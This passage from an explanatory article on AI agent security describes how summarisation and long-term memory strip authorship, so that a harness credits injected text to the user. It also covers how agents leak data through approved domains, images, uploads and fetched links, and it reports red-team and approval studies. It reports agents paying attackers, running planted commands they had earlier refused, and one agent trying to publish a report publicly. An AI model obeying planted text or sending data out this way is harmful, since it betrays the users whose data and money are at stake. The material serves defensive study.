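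The harness must also control who can set the field. GitLab's *Gateway chat.send ACP-only provenance guard could be bypassed by client identity spoofing* (2026) describes provenance fields that OpenClaw reserved for one kind of client. OpenClaw relied on clients to declare their kind when they connected and didn't verify it, so another client could claim to be the right kind and supply its own provenance.

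Finally, developers need to test these protections together and after routine changes. In another experiment by Xia and colleagues, an operator switched a policy plugin from observing to enforcing, and the harness moved it behind a plugin that asks for human approval. The operator then approved a prohibited edit, which ran without any policy decision. The harness gave no warning, both plugins were still active, and the policy plugin still blocked a forbidden read. The researchers found the problem only by matching each edit to the policy's own log, and they advise operators to check after such a change that a real edit still reaches the policy.

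## What summaries and long-term memory do to provenance

A harness can store every label correctly and still lose the record of who said what when it summarizes a long conversation. A model rewrites the old messages, and one sentence of the summary may combine the user's request, a colleague's remark and text a stranger planted.

### How compaction works

A model accepts only a limited amount of input. Compaction keeps a long session within that limit:

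1. The harness measures the conversation as it grows. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) writes the trigger as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. If L is 200,000 and α is 0.8, compaction starts at 160,000 tokens.
2. The harness sends the history to a model, called the compactor, with a prompt that asks for a summary.
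3. The harness replaces the history with the summary. Some harnesses also keep certain messages word for word, such as the most recent ones.
4. The model continues from the summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, anything the compactor left out no longer reaches the model in later steps.
5. When the conversation gets too long again, the harness repeats the process, so the next summary is partly a summary of the last one.

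Suppose the office assistant has read the week's mail and a few web pages. After compaction, its summary might include these lines:

- The user wants replies to urgent mail only.
- The manager needs an answer about Thursday's meeting.
- This month's rent goes to the account ending 4417.

The last line would look the same whether it came from the user, the landlord or a stranger. Compaction prompts tend to organise a summary by what the agent will need. The one in pi, an open-source coding agent, produces headings for the goal, constraints, progress, key decisions and next steps, but none for who supplied the information. The prompts in Claude Code also ask for details such as names, numbers and exact wording. An account number therefore has a good chance of surviving, while the sender's name may seem unnecessary.

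A more capable model can't recover the author from the summary later. *KVMem* (2026) explains that because compaction discards information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can produce the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). If the landlord supplied the account in H₁ and a stranger supplied it in H₂, the summary doesn't show which happened. The compactor could have included "according to an email from an unknown sender", but it has to select what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter.

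*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often this kind of qualification disappears when there is no attack. Hu gave models claims that an action was authorised, each marked as unverified. The unverified status was missing from 10–13% of 60 summaries, or 17% counting those that kept only a weaker caveat. Across 250 notes, models that compressed text for an agent's memory lost the status in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Safety monitors that had respected the unverified status approved risky actions more often when it was missing.

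The harness could give the whole summary the combined label of everything the compactor read. That is safe but leads to over-tainting, because even the user's instructions become untrusted. *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests keeping every message and giving the agent a tool to look up old ones, mainly because repeated compaction loses more detail each time. This would also help with provenance, because if the assistant looked up the email about the rent, the harness would know which message it came from and could reapply that message's label.

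### When the compactor can't tell who spoke

Some harnesses give the compactor a list of messages, each with its role in a separate field. Others first flatten the conversation into plain text, with a label before each message to show who is speaking. In *Compaction Laundering*, a study for the security company Pixee, Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined nine open-source harnesses and found that five flatten the conversation. None of the five neutralised imitation labels inside tool outputs, so a web page could contain what looked like a message from the user, a flaw that closely resembles SQL injection.

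Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in a tool output, then ran each harness's own conversion method and compaction prompt five times with each of three models. Another model judged whether the summary attributed the approval to the user.

| How the compactor received the conversation | Harness | False attributions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened into plain text | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
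| Flattened into plain text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Flattened into plain text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Messages with typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The summaries from the typed harnesses often kept the planted text too, but attributed it to a document. In a separate test with pi, false attributions fell from 87% to 6% when the same words appeared without the imitation label. The compactor therefore correctly records what the user seems to have said, but the harness has labelled the text with the wrong speaker. For the same reason, a prompt rule against following planted instructions helped only partly. Dabirsiaghi tried Gemini CLI's rule on flattened conversations, and it lowered the rate by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model.

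False attributions are also hard to remove. With pi, one appeared in every trial at every length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens. In a test of 18 conversations, four more rounds of compaction neither removed any false attributions nor added new ones.

Agents acted on the false approval less reliably. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to an agent that could run commands without asking anyone. It ran the attacker's command in all five trials with short sessions, but in only two of five once the session exceeded about 100,000 tokens. With long sessions, the rate was one in five for three of the other four flattening harnesses and four in five for OpenHands, which truncates each message before summarising. Overall, the rate in full-length sessions was roughly 20–40%.

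The agent ran the command just as often when the approval really came from the user, in five of five short sessions and two of five long ones. It seems to have been wary of the command itself, so the lower rate in long sessions doesn't mean that it had detected the forgery. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the agent never ran the command in these tests when nobody had planted an approval.

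Dabirsiaghi also tested the complete pi program with a scripted user. After compaction, the agent ran the command in three of the six sessions with planted text and in none of the five without it. In the successful attacks, the agent had already inspected the command and refused to run it, but the summary did not preserve that decision. When Dabirsiaghi added a thorough security review by the agent to the conversation, the review usually survived compaction, and only one of 40 attacks succeeded. Compaction can thus remove an agent's own earlier judgement as well as the names of other authors.

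Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to all five projects. The simplest repair is to neutralise imitation labels before flattening the conversation. A harness can also check the finished summary, because it still has the user's real messages. Dabirsiaghi's check compares each statement attributed to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the statement is closer to the untrusted text, the harness demotes it to unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly demoted 9%. Requiring an exact match would have demoted at least 72% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

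The 77% comes from attacks written before the check existed, and Dabirsiaghi expects an attacker who imitated the user's wording to do better. The 2% comes from only four ordinary sessions. The check is useful as a second layer, but typed roles had already prevented every false attribution in this test.

### Who speaks after the summary

Typed roles show the compactor who wrote each message, but they don't determine which role the harness gives the summary, and that role matters to any program that later reads the conversation. Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code had no false attributions in Dabirsiaghi's test, yet all three put the summary into the conversation as a user message. Fei and colleagues found the same in the code of Claude Code and six other harnesses. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded (100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex when it compacted locally), the summary became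 a user message.

This undermines defences that base an agent's permissions on the user's request. Progent, for example, derives its policy (the permitted tool calls and limits on their arguments) from the latest user message, which may be the summary after compaction. Progent's developers derive the policy only once per session, which avoids the problem but prevents the agent from doing much beyond the first request. Fei and colleagues instead had Progent write a new policy for each request, because agents with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 test sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy was rewritten.

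The first experiment tested whether the summary's position alone could change the policy. In banking tasks with a planted instruction, Progent granted new permissions in 21 of 30 cases when the summary was in the position of the latest user message, and 16 of those policies named the attacker's account. When the same summaries appeared as tool outputs, the policy didn't change in any of 28 cases.

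In a more worrying experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice. An attacker had written the notice, and it listed a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay that month's rent. Fei and colleagues produced the summaries with two recent OpenAI models, using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex, and had two models generate policies from those summaries.

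| What the notice contained | Summaries that flagged it as suspicious | Policies from the summary that allowed the attacker's account, GPT-4o | The same, GPT-5.5 | Policies from the user's own words, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different account, as plain data | 30 of 319 | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) | None |
| A planted instruction | 159 of 159 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | None |

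The compactors flagged every instruction aimed at the agent, but they usually recorded a plain account number as an ordinary fact, next to the one the user had given. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini and working from such summaries paid the attacker in 33 of 80 trials.

The compactor can also misattribute a decision when no attacker is involved. Fei and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from a Codex user about a summary that presented the assistant's plan as one the user had authorised.

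### A limit on judging by text alone

Better compactors might seem to be the answer, since the ones in this experiment already flagged every planted instruction. Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how far this can go. Their result covers any text-only pipeline, meaning one that receives no information about who wrote which part of its input beyond the text itself. A compactor followed by a policy generator is an example. For every such pipeline,

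p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The terms are as follows:

- t is everything the pipeline reads. It includes one record of interest, such as a notice that states an account number.
- P_L is the probability distribution of t when a legitimate source, such as the landlord, wrote the record.
- P_A is the distribution of t when an attacker wrote it.
- p_L is the probability that the resulting policy allows a payment to the account in the record, given that a legitimate source wrote it.
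- p_A is the same probability, given that an attacker wrote it.
- TV is the total variation distance, which measures how distinguishable the two distributions are. For a finite set of possible texts, it is half the sum of |P_L(t) − P_A(t)| over all of them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

Suppose that rent notices differ in only one informative way, which is whether they give the tenant's correct flat number. The landlord includes it in 90% of notices and an attacker manages to in 70%. Then

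TV = ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

A pipeline that allows 90% of payments requested by the landlord must therefore allow at least 70% of those requested by the attacker. It reaches this limit by allowing exactly the notices with the right flat number, which gives p_L = 0.9 and p_A = 0.7. It could refuse more forgeries only by refusing more genuine notices too. For example, if it allowed a random half of the notices with the right number, it would accept 35% of the forgeries and 45% of the genuine notices. If the attacker learned to include the flat number as often as the landlord does, TV would fall to 0, and the pipeline would have to allow both parties' requests at the same rate.

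To prove this, suppose the pipeline allows the payment for a text t with some probability g(t). This probability can't depend on who wrote t, because the pipeline receives only the text. Its success rates for the two writers can therefore differ only to the extent that the writers produce certain texts more or less often, which TV measures. The bound is tight, meaning that some text-only pipeline reaches it.

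This helps explain the table of rent notices. A landlord has no reason to address instructions to a tenant's AI agent, so a planted instruction is easy to distinguish from the contents of a genuine notice, but a forged account number looks like a real one. The bound doesn't predict the 91%, though, because it only limits how well a pipeline can separate forged notices from genuine ones. A pipeline could satisfy the bound by refusing the account in every notice. The policies derived from the user's own words did this, which was right in the experiment because the user had already named an account.

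### Carrying the user's words across unchanged

Fei and colleagues therefore separate what the agent reads from what determines its permissions. The agent still gets the summary, while the policy generator receives only the messages the user really wrote:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag to it. The tag covers the text, the session and the message's place in the sequence, and the key that creates it is kept where the agent can't read it.
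2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list. The compactor can summarise everything else.
3. Before the policy generator runs, a gate checks every tag, the order of the messages and whether any are missing. If all is well, it passes on the user's messages and nothing else. If a check fails, the agent gets an empty policy, which allows no tool calls.

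A genuine message can mislead when it appears at the wrong time, so tags alone would not be enough. An attacker might replay last month's payment request, or leave out the user's message cancelling it. The gate may also accept outputs from tools the developer has chosen to trust, which it tags in the same way.

The researchers then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
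|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| User's tagged messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| User's tagged messages | Summary, as a tool output | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's tagged messages | Only the user's messages | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary, and the agent completed more of the user's tasks than without the gate. The one successful attack in the fourth row had also succeeded without compaction, so compaction didn't cause it. The agent was most useful without the summary, although an agent in the middle of a long task would often need it.

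No attacks succeeded in 40 sessions, but the true success rate could be as high as about 9%. In five or six of the sessions where the agent read the summary, the gate's policy would have allowed the attacker's call because the user's request hadn't specified a recipient, but the agent happened not to complete it. The gate also withstood eight kinds of attack on the stored records themselves, including replayed, reordered and missing messages. Fei and colleagues ran all of these tests on recorded benchmark sessions and have not yet built the gate into a working product.

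The gate's design has other limits. If the user pastes a stranger's text into a message, the gate treats that text as the user's. It also can't help when the user lets a document supply a value, as in "pay the rent to whatever account the notice gives". The policy generator again has to decide whether to believe the notice, and the same bound applies. The only way past the bound is to establish where the notice came from, for example by checking that the landlord's system signed it.

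OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of the idea. Codex's reviewer, Guardian, checks calls with side effects against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues edited the summary in some stored sessions to include a claim that the user had requested a payment to the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments and the new one approved none.

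When the history stayed inside one running program, their own implementation of this rule gave the policy generator and the gate the same text in all 40 sessions. It failed when the history passed through a file that the agent could edit, because a copied message in that file could still carry the user role. So a harness doesn't need the cryptography if it keeps the user's messages in storage the agent can't write to.

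### Notes that outlast the session

Many agents also save notes to a long-term memory in one session and look them up in another. This separates a statement from its author even further than compaction does. Suppose the office assistant reads a stranger's email in March saying that the landlord has changed banks, and saves a note of it. When the user asks it to pay the rent in May, the assistant finds a note in its own words, and the conversation that would show where the information came from ended weeks ago.

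OpenClaw gives every stored passage one of four origin classes: owner, agent, untrusted or system. It stores the class outside the text, so a false attribution to the owner inside a note can't raise the note's rank, and it never defaults to "owner". After a tool returns something from the network, OpenClaw marks all the assistant's later messages in that turn as tainted, and its memory treats them as untrusted.

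OpenClaw uses these classes when it consolidates the agent's memory, a periodic process it calls dreaming. It removes untrusted and system material before it builds the prompt for the model that does the consolidation. When it merges two entries that it has tracked from their original sessions, the merged entry keeps both origins. The program maintains these records itself rather than relying on the model to pass them on.

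OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges several gaps. A tool with access to the memory files can write to them directly, which bypasses the exclusions, and the documentation doesn't claim immunity to every poisoning attack. A user can delete the entries from a particular session and stop OpenClaw from importing it again, but has to look separately for paraphrases, untracked entries and copies elsewhere. The taint rule may leave another gap, since the documentation describes it as covering only the turn in which the network content arrived. The model can still read that content in the next turn and could then write a note based on it.

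Two research systems try to preserve the connection between a note and its sources. In the first, Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, have the writer of each memory entry sign it, and record which earlier entries it came from. A signature alone proves little here, because the agent really did write the summary of the stranger's email. Each connection between an earlier entry p and a new entry c therefore has a weight w(p, c) from 0 to 1 for how much p influenced c. The new entry gets the worst trust level among its strong sources:

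trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Higher numbers mean less trust, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content, and the developer chooses the threshold τ. If a note descends from an external document through connections that all exceed τ, it stays untrusted no matter how many times the agent rewrites it. The harness refuses sensitive actions that rely on such a note.

Ouyang and Hou tested a case in which the agent summarised a supplier's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. When the harness relied on signatures alone, it treated the summary as trusted and allowed an email based on it. The MemLineage defence kept the summary's link to the document and blocked the email. This test was scripted, but they also tried the task with real models. GPT-5.3 Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials with no defence and in none with MemLineage.

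The weights are hard to estimate. The safest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved, which causes over-tainting. Asking another model to estimate the influence is more precise but can miss a real connection. In one simulation, the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewriting, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the fifth rewriting no longer has a strong source, so MemLineage labels the note as trusted. Ouyang and Hou chose this default to avoid attributing a note to an untrusted source without evidence, and say that developers can reverse it if they accept more false alarms. Reversing it seems better for a note that could trigger a payment.

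In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) objects to any reliance on estimated connections because an attacker may be able to weaken them, just as an attacker can make a note's text look harmless. Louck's system assigns authority when content first arrives, according to the channel it came through. Content from outside can never justify an action by itself, and neither can a summary of it, a trusted tool's output that repeats it, or several planted notes that appear to confirm one another. Outside content can support an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that particular action.

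Louck used a model checker, a program that examines every state a small system can reach, to establish three results:

- Defences that judge a note by its content or by connections derived from its content can fail when the agent rewrites the note.
- Without a record of origin made at the time of writing, an attack can succeed.
- With that record and the rule about independent confirmation, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

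The checked system had only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the last result towards larger systems with an argument that is partly checked by computer and partly done by hand.

In a benchmark with eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a note succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and with a defence that scored content. They succeeded 47% of the time with a defence based on connections, and never with Louck's system. Louck's system still allowed every legitimate action that had independent confirmation. Louck also tested it with Mem0, a widely used memory program that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 trials without the defence and in none with it, because the system kept the record of origin outside Mem0.

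The zeros are less surprising than they look, because Louck assumes that the harness labels every channel correctly, and the rule then forbids the actions that the benchmark counts as attacks. The comparison also puts systems such as CaMeL and FIDES at a disadvantage, because Louck represents them with a rule that trusts everything in memory. That rule scored the same 68% as no defence, but the systems were designed for a single session, and a developer could store their labels with each note. The benchmark does show that the strict rule needn't block legitimate work when confirmation is available. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist in practice. Where they don't, the user has to approve the action.

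Like FIDES and CaMeL, Louck's system doesn't prevent false answers. If the user asks where to send the rent, the office assistant could still give the stranger's account number. The system shows where the information came from, but the user has to notice this before making the payment by hand.

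## Limiting what can leave, and who approves it

A harness can prevent data theft even when it has no record of who wrote a piece of text, because stolen data has to leave through an outbound channel. Willison calls external communication "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. The other two parts of the trifecta are harder to restrict because the user wants the agent to read private data, and text from strangers arrives by too many routes to keep out. In a case from August 2025, Zenity Labs showed that a planted support ticket could make Cursor, a coding agent, leak a credential. Cursor advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content, which Willison thought would be pretty difficult. An outbound call is easier to control because a program can check its destination, even if an attacker has misled the model.

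The developer has to find all the channels first, and public reports describe at least seven.

| Channel | How the data leaves | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | In the address the agent opens | Cursor and the support ticket |
| Image | In the address from which the user's browser loads it | EchoLeak |
| Link | In the address, if the user clicks on it | Willison's original post on the trifecta |
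| Search query | In the query | Notion |
| Email | In the message, or in images that load when someone opens it | Microsoft Copilot Cowork |
| Upload | In a file sent to an approved service | Claude Cowork |
| Shared record | In text that outsiders can read | Supabase |

Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets an agent read and change them. Willison recounts how the security firm General Analysis showed that an agent could copy private records into a support ticket, where the customer who filed it could read them. The agent never contacted an outside address, so blocking its internet access would not have prevented the leak. Supabase's documentation recommends read-only access, which stops the agent from writing to the ticket.

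### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many of these channels at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents it as protection for users at higher risk, alongside warning labels for certain features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. Lockdown Mode was at first available only on some plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise. By June OpenAI was extending it to personal accounts, including free ones (Willison, 2026, *5th June 2026*).

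Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. It doesn't try to keep planted instructions away from the model.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
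| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but the user can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Memory, image generation and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
| Codex | Network access unchanged |

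Cached pages help because ChatGPT doesn't have to contact the website, so the site's owner never sees the address ChatGPT asked for. A company that turns on Lockdown Mode for its staff still has to restrict Codex separately, which is important because a coding agent often has access to private files and a command line.

OpenAI says the setting is meant for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and can accept the loss of function, which is considerable. A journalist protecting a source might not miss agent mode, but someone who pays for ChatGPT mainly for research would lose much of what they pay for. Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat.

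In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them to allow only apps they trust, and to let those apps make changes only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. Reading through a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out directly, but it can still supply private data that leaks through another channel. The administrators' choices work much like the permitted-flow check in FIDES, except that administrators decide once for each kind of action, without knowing what data a particular call will contain.

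Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. At launch, OpenAI wrote of "deterministically preventing outbound network requests", as quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). According to the current help page, the setting limits these requests, but leaks remain possible through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. A planted instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

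### Opening only addresses that already exist

Blocking all live web access would make the office assistant's fetch_page tool nearly useless. Anthropic limits Claude's similar tool, web_fetch, by provenance. The tool may open an address only if that address has already appeared in a source that Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, from the Chinese edition of its developer documentation, lists three accepted origins:

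- the user's messages;
- the results of client tools, which the developer's own program runs;
- earlier results from web search or web_fetch.

The tool refuses an address that appears only in Claude's own output or in the system message. It also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the key appears in the system message or the user's text.

To send the user's salary to a stranger's website, the model would have to write a new address with the salary in it. The tool won't open that address because it doesn't appear in any accepted source. A link from an untrusted stranger is acceptable because the stranger wrote it without knowing the salary. Under this rule, the office assistant could open the meeting agenda that the manager linked to, which FIDES blocked because the conversation contained private mail.

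The rule depends on correctly identifying where an address came from, and a message's role is a poor guide to that. In September 2025 Willison pointed out that many applications insert untrusted text into user messages, so an address in a user message may not be one the user chose. A client tool can also repeat a new address that Claude wrote, perhaps in an error message, making the address appear to come from the tool. Anthropic warns developers about this and provides a setting, url_sources, that lets them exclude particular tools or switch off any of the three origins.

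### The gap disclosed in July 2026

In *15th July 2026*, Willison (2026) described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in the Claude chat app. The app's version of web_fetch could open links in pages it had already fetched. An attacker who controlled a page could write all of its links in advance, and Claude's choice of which to open could then reveal something about the user. In Paul's demonstration, a series of these choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations.

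Labels on text miss this kind of leak because no private text appears in any of the addresses. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by no longer letting web_fetch follow links from the pages it fetches, a change that Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports.

The fix applied to the chat app, but Anthropic's developer products still accept such links by default. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that on 7 October Anthropic extended the rule to Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. There, web_fetch accepts addresses from the text of user messages, search results and pages it fetched earlier, but not from attached documents, the command line or MCP tools. This version is therefore stricter about addresses from tools than the general developer version, but just as permissive about links in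 web pages.

Developers who use the general version with private data can exclude earlier web_fetch results through url_sources. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an older English edition of the documentation, warns that some risk of leaks remains and suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of requests or permitting only known safe domains. Limiting requests helps against this kind of leak because a single choice between links reveals very little. Since 20 October, an organisation's administrators have also been able to turn web_fetch off for everyone or set lists of allowed and blocked domains.

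### When the approved destination is the weak point

A list of permitted domains is stricter than the web_fetch rule, provided nobody can use a listed domain to collect stolen data. Willison called finding domains that meet this condition "a tricky proposition". In the four cases below, the agent sent data only where its restrictions allowed, but an attacker could still obtain it.

| Product | Approved destination | Assumption that failed | Reported fix |
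|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain that could supply images | Salesforce still controlled the domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked output to untrusted addresses |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public website on the default list | An attacker couldn't see requests to the site | Google listed the issue as known and was working on a fix |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | Uploads would stay out of an attacker's reach | None in Willison's account |
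| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | The user's own inbox | Only the user would receive the data | None in Willison's account |

Salesforce's Agentforce provides AI agents for sales and customer service. The untrusted content came from a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about an enquiry, instructions planted in it could make the agent put other customers' contact details into the address of an image. Salesforce's policy let the browser load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received the data.

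Noma described the expired domain as "a trusted exfiltration channel" in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce fixed one bad entry by recovering the domain. It also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agents' output, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). This adds a second check, but someone still has to keep the list accurate as domains change owners.

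The approved site in Google Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, was a service that lets anyone create a page and inspect the requests that reach it, so permitting the domain permitted every customer's page. PromptArmor's demonstration also bypassed a restriction on reading private files, because the restriction covered the agent's file-reading tools but not its command line. Willison notes that Google's page for security researchers listed leaks through the browser agent among the known issues the company was working to fix.

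Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's API. PromptArmor showed that the agent could still upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described a similar use of the API, through Claude's code-running tool, in 2025. A list of domains can't prevent this, because legitimate traffic and stolen files go to the same domain. The harness would also have to check which account receives the data.

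The Copilot Cowork case shows that the office assistant could leak data even under the seemingly safe restriction of letting send_email write only to the user. Microsoft's agent could email its own user without approval. When the user opened the message, it could load images from outside websites, and the requests for those images could carry data out. Willison adds that this data could include links for downloading files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, without logging in.

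In all four cases, the allowlist named a destination, but the safety of the data depended on who could read it there. FIDES checks the readers directly. If it treated image addresses as it treats untrusted links, it would have blocked the message in the Copilot case. But the harness would still need to know accurately who the readers are, and in the Agentforce case they changed when a domain registration lapsed.

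### How often people refuse a dangerous command

When a harness can't establish that a call is safe, it can ask the user to approve it. FIDES, RTBAS, CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two all rely on user approval for some calls, and MCP's annotations can trigger a request for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives some of the best evidence on how well people judge these requests.

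For a study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's tool calls in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

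| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of all commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Fatigue was part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users show signs of fatigue too. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, although that rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the requests.

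The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. The study also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks a harmless command, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so auto mode probably isn't very obstructive. But those customers chose to use it, and may have been more productive anyway.

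Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than single commands, and users see fewer of them. Tracking labels is therefore useful even if a person makes the final decision, because it can reduce the number of approval prompts. RTBAS, for example, produced far fewer unnecessary prompts once it tracked which text mattered. The office assistant could send routine replies without approval, and interrupt the user only if an email would show private text to someone new or if a stranger had supplied the recipient's address.

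### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure resistance to prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. The comparison included Codex, which has its own automated reviewer.

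| Product and mode | Models | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | None |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Latest Claude models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, automated review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row matters most for judging auto mode because it shows that almost every attack on the Claude models failed even without permission checks. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The result is better evidence that the models resist attacks than that auto mode's reviewer stops them. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to stop, and it prevented roughly two thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

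The comparison between the companies has limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same simple browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had optimised their instructions against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the test. Adaptive attackers such as Shade have done much better, even against the later Fable 5.1 with classifiers on.

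None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but attacks could still work in as many as 5% of similar scenarios. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If all 720 were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

Two other results in the article are less perfect and perhaps more informative. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves,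 so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

### Willison's objection

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Cat Wu of Anthropic had said earlier that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

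Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constant requests for approval. He objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package comes with instructions to run a second package before testing, and the second package steals data. Many legitimate packages come with similar instructions, so the agent's command looks like ordinary setup work.

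This objection is stronger than the one about percentages, because the command is the same whether the second package is legitimate or malicious, and neither a person nor a model can tell which it is by reading the command. A reviewer could look up where the package came from or examine its code, but that takes more work than approving a line of text. In accidents, nobody is trying to disguise anything, so the command usually shows what is wrong. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

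Anthropic has added some firmer limits to auto mode, which now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, but this only works if the classifier recognises that a command does so. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

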